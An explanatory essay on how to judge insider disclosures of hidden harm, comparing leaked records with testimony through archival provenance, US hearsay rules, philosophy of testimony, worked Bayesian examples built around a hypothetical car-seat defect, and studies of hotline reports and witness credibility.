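# Documents and testimony as grounds for believing insider disclosures of hidden harm

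## What insiders bring out: records, recollections and mixtures of the two

In an insider disclosure, commonly called whistleblowing, a person who learned of a hidden harm through a job reports it to an authority, a journalist or the public. The insider can be a current or former employee, a contractor or an official, and the harm can be anything from accounting fraud to a dangerous product. Outsiders usually cannot check for themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the report based on any documents the insider brought out and what the insider can tell them.

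Suppose a test engineer at a company that sells infant car seats finds that the buckle springs open in some crashes, and her managers go on selling the seat. If she tells the safety regulator, she is making an insider disclosure.

A record is a document, message, log or image that someone made inside the organisation before the dispute began, such as the laboratory's spreadsheet of crash tests. Testimony is what an insider says from memory, sworn or unsworn, named or anonymous, such as the engineer's account of the meeting where a manager told her to stop testing. The main difference is timing. The engineer is already in a dispute by the time she talks to the regulator, while whoever filled in the spreadsheet probably wasn't in one yet.

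A record is authentic if it is what its bearer claims it is. For example, a spreadsheet presented as a laboratory's figures from March is authentic if the laboratory produced it then and nobody has altered the figures since. According to the entry for *authenticity* in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, a genuine record is not necessarily reliable. A technician can mistype a number into an authentic spreadsheet.

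Provenance is the history of who held a record between its making and its publication. The spreadsheet might have gone from the company's server to the engineer's memory stick, then to her lawyer, then to a newspaper. The same society's entry on *chain of custody* cites the archivist Hilary Jenkinson's view that records are almost certainly authentic as long as they stay with the body that created them or pass to a responsible successor. An insider who leaves with a memory stick breaks that chain, so she needs another way to show that the file is real.

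Selection is the choice of which records to bring out. If the engineer copies the nine tests in which the buckle opened and leaves behind the four hundred in which it held, the reader gets the wrong idea even though every page is genuine. Corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the first one. An example is a hospital report on a child thrown from the same model of seat, written by a doctor who has never heard of the engineer. Three newspapers repeating her interview would not corroborate her account, because all three depend on it.

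### From the original file to the anonymous remark

Evidence ranges from pure records to pure testimony, with many grades in between. The original electronic file is at the record end and carries metadata, the hidden details of who created it, when, and sometimes who edited it. A copy keeps the text but may lose some of the metadata. A screenshot keeps only the picture, which anyone can crop.

Insiders often have good reason to choose evidence lower in this range. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence*, a guide for technology employees, warns that companies can detect screenshots. It recommends photographing the screen with a separate device and removing the photograph's metadata. This is sensible for someone afraid of exposure, but it can make the photograph harder to verify, because the details that could identify the photographer are often the ones a stranger would use to check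 when and where it was taken.

Notes written at the time are part record and part recollection. The handbook advises insiders to write things down as they happen instead of reconstructing them later, and to include the dates of the misconduct, of their attempts to raise it and of any retaliation. A *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* for congressional offices lists notes of phone calls as documentary evidence, alongside emails and photos. As grounds for belief, though, such notes seem closer to testimony. The engineer's diary can show that she has told the same story since March, which protects her against the charge that her memory has drifted. But it can't corroborate her testimony, because both come from her. If she began the diary because her lawyer told her to, the dispute was arguably already under way.

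The next kind of disclosure is a sworn statement from memory. The oath exposes the witness to punishment for lying, though it gives the listener no new way to check the facts. According to the *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets, an insider whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. To qualify, the insider must declare the information under penalty of perjury. The programme therefore gives insiders a motive to exaggerate but also makes them liable to punishment if they lie.

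The anonymous remark to a reporter is at the far end. "Anonymous" can mean different things. Usually the reporter knows who the source is and the readers don't, so at least one person has been able to ask how the source came to know. Similarly, an insider can seek an award from the SEC without giving the agency a name, but only through a lawyer, who must receive a signed form. A post from an account whose owner nobody can identify is much weaker evidence, because there is no one to question. The news agency AP forbids its journalists to quote such posts.

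The grades are ordered by how much a stranger can check without trusting the insider, from the original file down to the anonymous remark. This is not a ranking by truth, since the file may contain a mistake and the remark may be accurate.

### Why most disclosures are mixed

Most insiders bring out both documents and their own recollections. Internal records are hard for outsiders to understand because colleagues write to each other in abbreviations, refer to meetings that were never minuted, and omit what they all already know. Suppose the engineer's file contains a message that reads "B7 again, park it". She can explain that B7 is the buckle and that in her department "parking" a fault meant never reopening it. The message makes it harder for the company to claim that she invented the problem after a quarrel with her manager.

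Frances Haugen's disclosure combined documents with testimony. According to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, she gave tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, then explained them in testimony. Official procedures can also include an explanation from the insider. The Office of Special Counsel, a US agency that receives disclosures from federal employees, passes credible ones to the head of the department concerned. According to its *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?*, the agency strongly recommends that investigators interview the insider first, so that she can explain her allegations.

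The records and recollections in a mixed disclosure support each other, though less than they first appear to. Other people wrote the messages, so their contents don't depend on the engineer's honesty. But she chose which ones to bring, and she is the one interpreting "park it". A listener who wants corroboration has to ask someone else from the department what the phrase meant, or see the messages she left behind.

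### Records that leave with the insider and records under compulsion

The messages she left behind may still become public through compelled disclosure, in which an organisation releases records because a subpoena, a court order or a regulator's demand requires it to. Boeing's internal messages about the 737 Max, for instance, became public after the company gave them to investigators.

When an insider carries out a file, the company can question whether it is genuine and complain about what is missing. It can hardly call a file a forgery after producing it from its own servers, but the company then controls the search. On one reading recorded in the archivists' dictionary, Jenkinson trusted unbroken custody because he thought the body that creates records has an interest in keeping them free from tampering. An organisation that is hiding a harm may have the opposite interest. The Supreme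 Court reasoned that Congress needs some power to compel information because volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026).

A subpoena also works poorly if nobody knows what to ask for, so an insider with no documents can be very useful by telling investigators where the records are. For example, an engineer can tell the regulator that the crash tests are in a spreadsheet on the laboratory's server, what the file is called, and who maintains it. *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, recommends that insiders hold back documents when they first approach Congress, to limit their legal liability, and instead summarise the matter and draw up a "roadmap" of what Congress can request. The Tech Worker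 Handbook adds that preparing such a list while still employed makes it harder for the company to destroy the evidence.

A pointer to a record can be checked. If investigators find the spreadsheet where the engineer said it would be, with the contents she described, her account is more credible, because someone inventing a story would probably fail that test. If they don't find it, the result is less clear, since either she was wrong or somebody deleted it.

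### Four things a disclosure can assert

A disclosure can contain several claims, though people often speak of "proving" it as if it contained only one. The engineer's disclosure contains at least four: that the buckle opened in tests, that the company knew, that it meant to keep this from buyers, and that children will die if sales continue. She could be right about the first two and wrong about the others.

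Either a test log or the testimony of a technician who watched the crash test can establish that an event happened. Sometimes outsiders can find out without the insider's help, as in this case, where a laboratory could buy the seat and crash-test it.

Records are strongest as evidence of who knew what, and when. An email with the test results attached has a date and a list of recipients. A manager can still say that he never opened it, but he has to say so about a particular message on a particular day. A witness who recalls that "everyone knew" leaves open who knew, and since when. The email, however, shows only that the information reached certain people. If they were junior staff, the directors may not have known, and whether "the company knew" then depends partly on whose knowledge counts.

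Intent is harder to establish, because people seldom write down that they mean to deceive, and an order to postpone further tests fits a cover-up and a budget cut about equally well. A witness can often help by explaining how the place normally worked, including whether managers usually postponed such tests, what they said aloud and kept out of email, and who had to approve a delay. But the witness can only infer a manager's motives. An engineer who says "He told me to delete the file because he was protecting his bonus" heard the order but is guessing at the reason. Occasionally, though, someone does put an order to delete a file in writing.

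Neither records nor witnesses can prove a forecast. An internal memo predicting forty deaths proves that someone made that prediction, which may be damning evidence of what the company knew. Whether the deaths occur depends on how many seats are in use, how often cars crash and whether the tests resemble real crashes. Records can supply some of those figures, and the forecast is then as good as the reasoning from them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future.

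Authorities can still act before the harm occurs. The SEC takes tips about violations that are "about to occur", and the Office of Special Counsel accepts disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. In both cases the insider has to point to an existing plan or defect that would cause the future harm.

### Who is listening, and how much proof they need

The same evidence can be enough for one audience and far too little for another, because the audiences have different decisions to make. (The rules that follow are American.)

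A regulator first has to decide whether to look into a disclosure. The Office of Special Counsel asks whether there is a "substantial likelihood", meaning a significant probability, that the information reveals wrongdoing. It wants credible information, "such as first-hand observation or documents", and will not rely on speculation or unsupported second-hand reports, so an eyewitness without documents can qualify at this stage. The office may also refer some of an insider's allegations and drop the rest. The SEC publishes no threshold of probability, but it says that specific, credible and timely tips are more likely to reach its investigators, such as those that name the people involved, describe particular transactions or point to non-public materials. Either agency may decline to act only because the insider offered too little evidence.

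Courts have to reach a verdict, and they have the most explicit standards. In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must persuade the jury that its claim is "more probably true than not true", according to *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Some civil claims need clear and convincing evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines as evidence that leaves a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. EBSCO's *Standards of proof* gives fraud as the usual example. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the ordinary civil standard translates easily into a number, a probability above one half. A juror who thinks it 60 per cent likely that the car-seat company hid the defect should find against the company in an ordinary civil suit but acquit it in a criminal trial.

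US law protects federal employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe that what they disclose is evidence of wrongdoing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. An employee can meet that test and still be mistaken, so a ruling that an insider deserved protection is weak evidence that the allegation was true.

A legislature investigates to help it make laws, not to reach a verdict. When a Senate committee investigated the Attorney General's failure to prosecute people after the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, a lower court objected that the senators were trying to determine his guilt. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the committee was studying how the Department of Justice worked, and Congress could legislate on that. An inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, but no rule fixes how probable an allegation has to be. Witnesses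 often testify under oath, but they have no right to cross-examine each other or present their own evidence. If the engineer and her chief executive both testify, the executive's lawyers may never get to question her, so even her sworn testimony is tested much less than it would be at a trial. Committees can do some checking beforehand in private depositions, and the House office's *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* has staff ask how the insider got the information and which colleagues could back it up.

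Newsrooms set their own rules for deciding whether to publish. AP's *When is it ok to use anonymous sources* allows anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation, and comes from a reliable source in a position to know. AP also routinely requires more than one independent source. If a story depends on leaked documents, the reporter must describe, as far as possible, how they were obtained.

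Editors disagree about how much a source's motive matters. AP wants its reporters to describe a source's reasons for talking when they are relevant. Vladimir Radomirovic, who edits the Serbian investigative site Pistaljka, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, "We judge the documents, not the whistleblower." He worries that employers and reporters end up investigating the insider and forget the wrongdoing. His approach seems right when the documents are plain and fairly complete. It works less well for testimony alone, where the insider's position and reasons make up much of what can be judged. A grudge can also affect which documents someone chooses to copy.

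The public has no formal rules for judging a disclosure. Most people see only the few lines of an email that an editor has chosen, and they can't call a witness or ask for the rest of the file. But they also have no deadline, so a reader can think the engineer is probably right about the buckle, not know whether her managers meant to deceive anyone, and reconsider when the other four hundred tests come out.

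## How much a record or a witness should change a listener's mind

Suppose a technician in the car-seat company's laboratory says that the buckle opened in test 31. Perhaps the strap tore and she mistook that for the buckle opening. She may be thinking of test 13. She may be lying. Or by "opened" she may mean that the buckle slipped a notch, as designed. Lawyers call these the dangers of perception, memory, sincerity and ambiguity. The list comes from the theory of hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true.

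Temple Law School's *Hearsay* describes law professor Laurence Tribe's triangle, which places the four dangers along two sides. One side is the listener's inference from the technician's words to what she believed, which can go wrong through ambiguity or insincerity. The other is the inference from her belief to what happened in the test, which can go wrong through faulty perception or memory. Establishing that the technician is honest and speaks plainly therefore leaves open whether she perceived and remembered the test correctly.

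American courts prefer to hear witnesses in person, under oath and open to cross-examination. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, explained why in notes printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but the committee wrote only of a "belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes mistakes. The committee also conceded that much evidence from outside the courtroom may be better than much of what witnesses say inside it.

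Cross-examination probably works worst on honest errors of memory, since the witness has nothing to hide. Stephanie Panzic, writing for the law firm Fenwick Elliott, describes a 1981 experiment that an English judge cited at the start of a judgment. The psychologists William Brewer and James Treyens asked 87 people to wait briefly in an office, then took them to another room and had them list what they had seen. Thirty per cent remembered books and ten per cent remembered a filing cabinet, though the office contained neither. The participants had just left the office and had no reason to lie. An insider who describes a meeting from two years ago may likewise be filling gaps in memory with what such meetings usually contain.

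A record made on the day largely avoids the problems of faulty memory and motives that arose later. If the technician typed "31: buckle open" into the spreadsheet that afternoon, she had to remember the result for only an hour or so, and the entry hasn't changed since, as her memory might have. She also can't have invented the result to win a quarrel that started a year later. But people have other reasons to write false things at work. A technician may fill in a result for a test she never ran, and an engineer may exaggerate a fault to get money for a new crash rig.

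The spreadsheet doesn't correct errors of perception, so if the technician misread the film of the crash, the entry is wrong. Ambiguity is usually worse on paper, because the reader can't question the author. A live witness may have a poor memory, but a listener who is unsure what she meant by "opened" can ask her.

A record is its author's testimony, given earlier and to a different audience. A leaked record also comes with the insider's testimony about what the file is and where she found it. That testimony can also go wrong in all four ways, which is why courts have separate rules for authenticating records.

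Most of these dangers disappear when a document matters because someone sent it, whether or not its contents are true. The drafters' example is a lawsuit involving General Motors over a cancelled dealership, in which customers' letters of complaint were evidence of why the franchise had ended. Nobody had to prove that the customers were right. Similarly, a parent's letter in the car-seat company's files shows that the company had a warning about the buckle, even if that parent had fitted the seat badly.

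What people did can also be evidence of what they believed. If the head of engineering quietly replaces the company's seat in his own car with a competitor's, he isn't trying to tell anybody anything, so he is hardly lying. The drafters thought that such conduct leaves almost no question of sincerity. He could still be wrong about the buckle, or he might have got the other seat as a present.

### Why courts admit a company's own papers

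The hearsay rule would keep out most company documents if it had no exceptions. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for records of a regularly conducted activity. The drafters' notes list several reasons given for why such records are unusually reliable: someone checks them systematically, making the same kind of entry every day builds habits of precision, the business relies on them, and the person making the entry has a duty to get it right. A log of crash tests fits all of these quite well. Engineers use it to decide what to change, so they would probably notice if it were often wrong.

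This reasoning applies only to people who are doing their jobs. In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a New York case of 1930, the court refused to admit a police report containing what a bystander had told the officer, because the bystander, unlike the officer, had no duty to be accurate. A complaints database has the same weakness. If a clerk types exactly what a parent says on the telephone, the entry is good evidence that the parent complained but weaker evidence that the buckle opened.

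The motive of the person who made a record is harder to handle. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a report that its train driver, who had since died, had made about a collision at a level crossing. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the report because the driver had made it for a lawsuit, not for running trains. The appeals court had described his statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark, dissenting in that court, objected that this reasoning would leave hardly any grocer's account book admissible. The drafters of the federal rules later chose to admit routine records unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. Under the newer wording in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the party opposing a record has to show that it is untrustworthy.

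Malaysia's competition authority uses much the same rule of thumb. Its guide, *MyCC's Quick "Rules" for Evaluating Evidence in Competition Cases*, ranks ordinary business documents that predate an investigation above both present testimony and documents created after the investigation began. English judges often reason this way too. In *Mansion Place v Fox*, one of the cases that Panzic discusses, two companies disagreed about what their representatives had agreed on the telephone. The judge thought both sides were honestly trying to remember the call, and turned to the documents from the time, including the defendant's own internal correspondence, which supported the claimant. In another case over a disputed call, the judge got no help from letters the parties exchanged after falling out. If the car-seat company commissions an "internal review" of the buckle after the engineer complains,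 that review deserves much less weight than the original log, although both are company documents.

The arguments for trusting business records apply only partly to the material insiders now tend to disclose, such as chat messages. Nobody systematically checks a chat message, and its author may be joking, venting or guessing. Like a log, it was written at the time of the events, but otherwise it is more like an overheard remark whose exact words have been preserved.

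Courts admit many internal messages anyway, for a reason that has little to do with reliability. Under Rule 801(d)(2), one side in a lawsuit may use the other side's own statements against it. A company's statements include its books and records, even those it never intended outsiders to see, and what its employees say about matters within their jobs while they still work there. The drafters attributed this rule to the adversary system and wrote that "No guarantee of trustworthiness is required". The speaker doesn't need first-hand knowledge. If a quality manager emails a colleague some canteen gossip about the buckle, a family suing the company can probably use the email, but that doesn't mean a judge has found the gossip believable.

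The rule used to be narrower. Courts asked whether the company had authorised the employee to speak for it, and because companies rarely authorise damaging statements, judges usually excluded the evidence. The present rule covers only statements made during employment, so the engineer's email to her manager counts as the company's statement, but an interview she gives after resigning does not.

A different rule, 804(b)(3), covers statements against the speaker's own interest when the speaker cannot testify. The drafters assumed that people don't say things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. If the engineer says "I approved that buckle and I shouldn't have", she risks her career and perhaps a lawsuit. Someone making up a story would more likely have left herself out of it. But the drafters noted that a suspect in custody who confesses and names an accomplice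 may be trying to please the police, and that the same words would be more convincing if said to an acquaintance. An insider who admits to a small part while negotiating for immunity is in a similar position.

When a manager writes "the buckle is junk" to a colleague, one reason to believe him is that he has little to gain by misleading that colleague. This reason disappears if he is, say, arguing for a rival supplier's buckle. It is still a better reason than treating the message as a statement against interest, as people often do with damning internal messages. The message fits that category poorly because the manager doesn't expect a regulator to read it, so he isn't knowingly risking harm to himself.

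Sevier, in *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, describes policymakers as having wavered between seeing the hearsay rule as a way to help courts reach correct decisions and seeing it as a way to give the parties a fair procedure. To the extent that the rule is about fairness rather than accuracy, a newspaper reader can reasonably give some weight to a statement that a court would refuse to hear.

### Whether a stranger's word deserves trust by default

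Philosophers disagree about whether a listener may believe a claim simply because someone made it. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that listeners are entitled to rely on what they are told until they have a reason to doubt it. His contemporary David Hume thought that testimony deserves only as much trust as experience justifies.

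Philosophers still hold Hume's view, now called reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it as the view that a listener needs positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, which must not ultimately rest on testimony, and must have no unanswered evidence that the statement is false.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady replied that testimony is too widespread for anybody to meet this demand. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* summarises his conclusion that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory, and that no one can justify it from the outside. Elizabeth Fricker defends a more moderate reductionism. She asks listeners only to assess the particular speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, not to justify trusting people in general.

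Reid and Fricker disagree about whether listeners should trust testimony by default, but the disagreement matters less for insider disclosures because the company usually denies the charge. The denial is also testimony, so if the engineer making the charge deserves trust by default, the company's spokesman does too. Since they can't both be right, a follower of Reid has to look for reasons to believe one over the other, roughly as Fricker would recommend.

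Coady's argument seems to defeat the common attitude of believing documents but never people. To believe the leaked spreadsheet, a reader has to trust the technician who filled it in, the insider who says where it came from and the newspaper that printed it. The strict version of reductionism also looks unworkable here, because almost everything a reader knows about the engineer, including that she is an engineer, came from somebody else's testimony. An ordinary reader could meet Fricker's requirement, at least in part, by asking what the engineer was in a position to know and whether anything in her account has already turned out wrong.

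### Putting numbers on it

The listener still has to decide how far to move. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the listener's odds before she considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are what her odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave her odds unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

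The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the car-seat company is hiding a dangerous buckle. Then the engineer comes forward. The regulator judges that an insider would be ten times as likely to tell such a story if it were true, perhaps because 30 per cent of real cover-ups produce a witness like her and 3 per cent of innocent companies do. Her testimony raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53 per cent, just enough to meet the standard of proof in an ordinary civil suit.

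Now suppose that the regulator has no witness, only a record: a message in which a manager appears to admit that the buckle is unsafe. If the harm is real, the chance of seeing a message like this is 0.2, since most cover-ups never produce a leak. If the harm isn't real, the regulator might still see one because somebody forged it, with probability 0.001, or because it is genuine but misleading, with probability 0.004. The manager might, for example, have been discussing a prototype that the company never sold. The total chance of seeing the message without real harm is therefore 0.005. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.005, or 40, which raises the probability that the harm is real from 10 per cent to about 82 per cent.

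With these numbers, the record is worth four times as much as the witness, but this advantage is fragile. Suppose genuine but misleading messages are more common than the regulator thought, with a probability of 0.019 instead of 0.004. This is easy to imagine at a large company, where an archive of several million messages will contain some that look terrible out of context. The chance of seeing such a message when there is no harm is then 0.02, the ratio falls to 10, and the record is worth only as much as the engineer's word.

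The same arithmetic shows how much it helps to prove a record authentic. If an expert rules out forgery completely in the original example, only the 0.004 remains, so the ratio rises from 40 to 50 and the probability from 82 to about 85 per cent. In the version with more misleading messages, the same finding raises the probability from 53 to 54 per cent. Authentication matters a great deal when forgeries are common, but when they are rare, most of the remaining doubt is about the message's meaning and context, which even a perfect forensic report does little to resolve.

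Further witnesses add more support the more independent they are. If a second engineer, who has never spoken to the first, gives a similar account with a ratio of 10, the odds become 100 to 9 and the probability rises from 53 to about 92 per cent. If most of what the second engineer knows came from the first, he would say much the same thing whether or not it was true. His ratio might then be only 1.5, which would raise the probability to about 63 per cent. A journalist could write "two insiders confirmed" in either case.

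This also applies to a witness who brings a record. The engineer's account and the message she chose aren't independent, so it would be wrong to multiply their ratios of 10 and 40 and conclude that the company is almost certainly guilty. Once the regulator has seen the message, her explanation might have a ratio of 2 instead of 10. The probability of guilt would then be about 90 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if the two were fully independent.

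The starting point also has a large effect, as the following table shows for the witness with a ratio of 10 and the record with a ratio of 40.

| Probability before the evidence | After the witness | After the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 82% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% |

Two sensible people can therefore read the same leaked message correctly and reach quite different conclusions. Someone who thinks car-seat companies almost never hide defects should still doubt the charge after seeing a fairly strong document. They need more evidence, and asking for it isn't necessarily bias.

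A record's likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. The message "B7 again, park it" is much more probable if the department knew about the buckle than if it didn't, so its ratio might be 40 for the claim that the department knew. The ratio might be only 2 for the claim that the department meant to deceive buyers, since a tight budget could explain the same words. A ratio of 2 would raise a 10 per cent probability to only about 18 per cent.

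Nobody can measure most of these quantities for a real disclosure, so a listener who states a probability of 81.6 per cent is claiming more precision than he has. The formula is still useful for finding out what an argument depends on. To use it, the listener has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the company were innocent, which is easy to forget when reading a shocking email.

### When the insider brings no papers

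Companies and commentators often point out that an insider has produced no documents. Whether this should count against her depends on how likely a truthful insider would have been to produce any.

Suppose that 80 per cent of truthful insiders in the engineer's position would bring papers, and that 10 per cent of liars would bring forged or misleading ones. (These numbers are also invented.) Then 20 per cent of truthful insiders and 90 per cent of liars would bring none, so the likelihood ratio for having no papers is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If the engineer's word had raised the regulator's probability to 53 per cent, the lack of papers should lower it to about 20 per cent.

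Now suppose the company locks its records down. Staff can read test results on one monitored terminal and can't copy anything. Only 5 per cent of truthful insiders bring papers, and 2 per cent of liars do. The ratio for having none is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and the regulator's probability goes from 53 to about 52 per cent. Because the company's security stops nearly all truthful insiders from bringing papers, the regulator learns practically nothing about the engineer from the missing papers.

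If documents would have made the listener more confident, their absence has to make her at least slightly less confident, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. At the locked-down company, documents would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raised the probability from 53 to about 74 per cent, while their absence lowers it by one percentage point.

The percentages in a real case depend on facts about the job. An accounts clerk who sends spreadsheets to outside auditors every week could easily have kept a copy, while a contractor who saw a slide during a meeting could not. An insider may also have left the papers behind because a lawyer told her to. A liar can give the same excuse, but a truthful insider can support it by saying exactly which file an investigator should ask for.

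In evidence law, Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to show that something didn't happen, provided that the organisation regularly kept records of that kind. If the laboratory logs every crash test and the log has no test 31, the gap weakens the technician's account of that test unless she can explain it. But if she describes a conversation in the car park, the lack of minutes doesn't count against her, because no one would have taken any. MyCC lists "The dog that didn't bark" among the things its investigators should notice, which is sound advice when the missing record is one that would normally have been made.

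Missing documents sometimes count against the side that held them. In *Vardy v Rooney*, an English libel case of 2022, the judge wanted to see WhatsApp messages between Rebekah Vardy and her agent. The agent claimed she had accidentally dropped her phone into the North Sea, and Vardy claimed she had lost her own copies when a backup failed. The judge was sceptical. Panzic explains that English courts may draw adverse inferences when a wrongdoer has parted with relevant evidence.

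The same calculation works for a company that refuses to release its test log. If 60 per cent of innocent companies would publish the log to clear their names, and 10 per cent of guilty ones would, a refusal has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and raises the probability from 53 to about 71 per cent. If innocent companies nearly always refuse too, because the log contains trade secrets or their lawyers forbid it, the refusal is very weak evidence. The federal rules' drafters were similarly cautious about silence in criminal cases. They considered a failure to deny an accusation fairly weak evidence, and noted that a suspect may keep quiet on a lawyer's advice, which is often why a company declines to comment too.

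### How listeners respond in practice

Company hotlines supply the largest body of data about which reports people accept. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems. Most of the reports had little to do with hidden harm to the public. Human-resources complaints such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9 per cent, business integrity 15.7 per cent, workplace safety 8.1 per cent and accounting only 0.7 per cent.

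In related work on over two million reports from 2004 to 2017, Stubben and Welch compared first-hand with second-hand information. The question was topical because President Trump had dismissed a whistleblower's complaint about one of his phone calls as second-hand, and an earlier form from the intelligence agencies' inspector general had required first-hand information for an urgent concern to be found credible. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. This is a relative figure. If managers substantiated a hypothetical 30 out of every 100 first-hand reports, they would substantiate about 44 out of every 100 second-hand ones.

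The researchers accept that a first-hand account of any given event is presumably more accurate, since details change in retelling, but they think second-hand reports are stronger evidence overall because of who files them. People complain to hotlines about petty wrongs done to themselves, such as a colleague moving their stapler, but rarely about petty wrongs done to others. And an employee who saw a fraud from close up may have taken part in it and be afraid to say so. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a second-hand report's lower accuracy is more than offset because so few people file one without a real problem behind it.

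The label "second-hand" also covers more than gossip. According to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019), it included employees who came across evidence of misconduct by accident but had not witnessed it. A clerk who finds a false invoice in a drawer would count as a second-hand reporter, even though most people would consider the invoice good evidence. First-hand reports were also more detailed and more often about personnel matters, while second-hand reports were disproportionately about accounting and business integrity. These differences in subject could explain some of the gap.

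A bigger difficulty is that a report counts as "substantiated" when management agrees with it, and management can be wrong or have something to hide. In *Not just hearsay and rumor* (2024), Stubben, Burris and colleagues followed the hotline analysis with experiments on why managers responded as they did. Managers tended to suspect self-interest in first-hand reports, and to assume that people pass on only legitimate concerns from others. Perhaps some second-hand reports were substantiated because managers trusted the reporters more, not because more of the reports were true. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) adds that managers claim to trust first-hand reports more. It also gives a larger gap than the 2019 work, with second-hand reports nearly twice as likely to be substantiated.

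There is some evidence that the second-hand reports contained real information. CLS Blue Sky Blog also reports that firms that received more of them had fewer lawsuits and government fines. This is only an association, and well-run firms might have both more talkative employees and fewer fines. The researchers had no access to the free text that employees entered, so the data can't be used to determine how much difference a document makes. But the hotline studies are evidence against dismissing an insider just because she heard about the matter from someone else.

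Insider witnesses in criminal courts are harder to assess because they may have helped commit the crimes. Chlevickaite (2023), in *What matters for assessing insider witnesses?*, ran an online experiment with 160 current and former practitioners of international criminal law, which covers war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. They read short invented cases and assessed the insider witness and the information in each one. When practitioners thought the witness was not credible, they also rated the information as less reliable, and poor information made the witness seem less credible. Overall, they gave more weight to the quality of the information than to the quality of the witness.

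A listener should trust the engineer more on other things if she correctly describes a test log that she couldn't have guessed at, and should trust her new claims less if she has lied before. The danger is that a listener may count the same fact twice. For example, a regulator who dislikes the engineer's manner may find her story less believable because of it, then cite the weak story as a further reason to doubt her.

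The practitioners also gave the same indicators different and sometimes contradictory meanings, according to *Towards a Model of (Insider) Witness Assessments in International Crime Cases*, which analyses written answers from a vignette survey of 160 practitioners. Mr Justice Eyre made a similar point about demeanour in *Mansion Place v Fox*, saying that one judge may take a witness's hesitation for evasion and another may admire it as care. The earlier research that Chlevickaite reviews found that people are poor at telling whether someone is lying, and that legal professionals appear to be no better. In some studies, listeners gave more credit to witnesses who seemed emotional, confident or attractive.

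Actual judgments give a somewhat better picture of how courts reason. In Chlevickaite's analysis of tribunal decisions, as summarised by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, judges found 28.2 per cent of the insider witnesses untrustworthy at the tribunal for Rwanda and 17.45 per cent at the one for the former Yugoslavia. They mentioned corroboration and contradiction more often than detail or coherence, which seems wise because a good liar can supply detail and coherence on his own. They paid surprisingly little attention to memory, trauma or the passage of time, though these can cause an honest witness to make mistakes.

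Insider witnesses can also take back their testimony, and some major international cases have collapsed because they did. If an insider hands over a genuine document and later disowns her explanation of it, listeners still have the document.

The public usually sees only a journalist's description of a witness or record. Sparks and Wagner (2025), in *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources*, tested how such descriptions affect belief. The Brechner Center's *Study* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 1,210 US residents read stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. Readers found a story more credible and informative when it attributed its information to public records obtained through freedom-of-information requests than when it cited academic experts, social media or no source. They rated stories citing social media about as poorly as stories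 citing no source.

The word "records" was enough to raise credibility, even though readers could not examine any. These were government documents on uncontroversial subjects, and readers may respond differently to papers an angry employee took from a company. Still, the finding suggests that the public is more likely to believe an insider who has documents, and that much of this advantage would remain even if the documents were misleading.

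Researchers have surprisingly neglected the separate question of whether evidence helps a whistleblower get the wrongdoing stopped. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Among those who had observed wrongdoing, people with convincing evidence were more likely to report it. This finding doesn't show whether their reports were believed. Near and Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, called empirical research on what makes whistleblowers effective "woefully absent".

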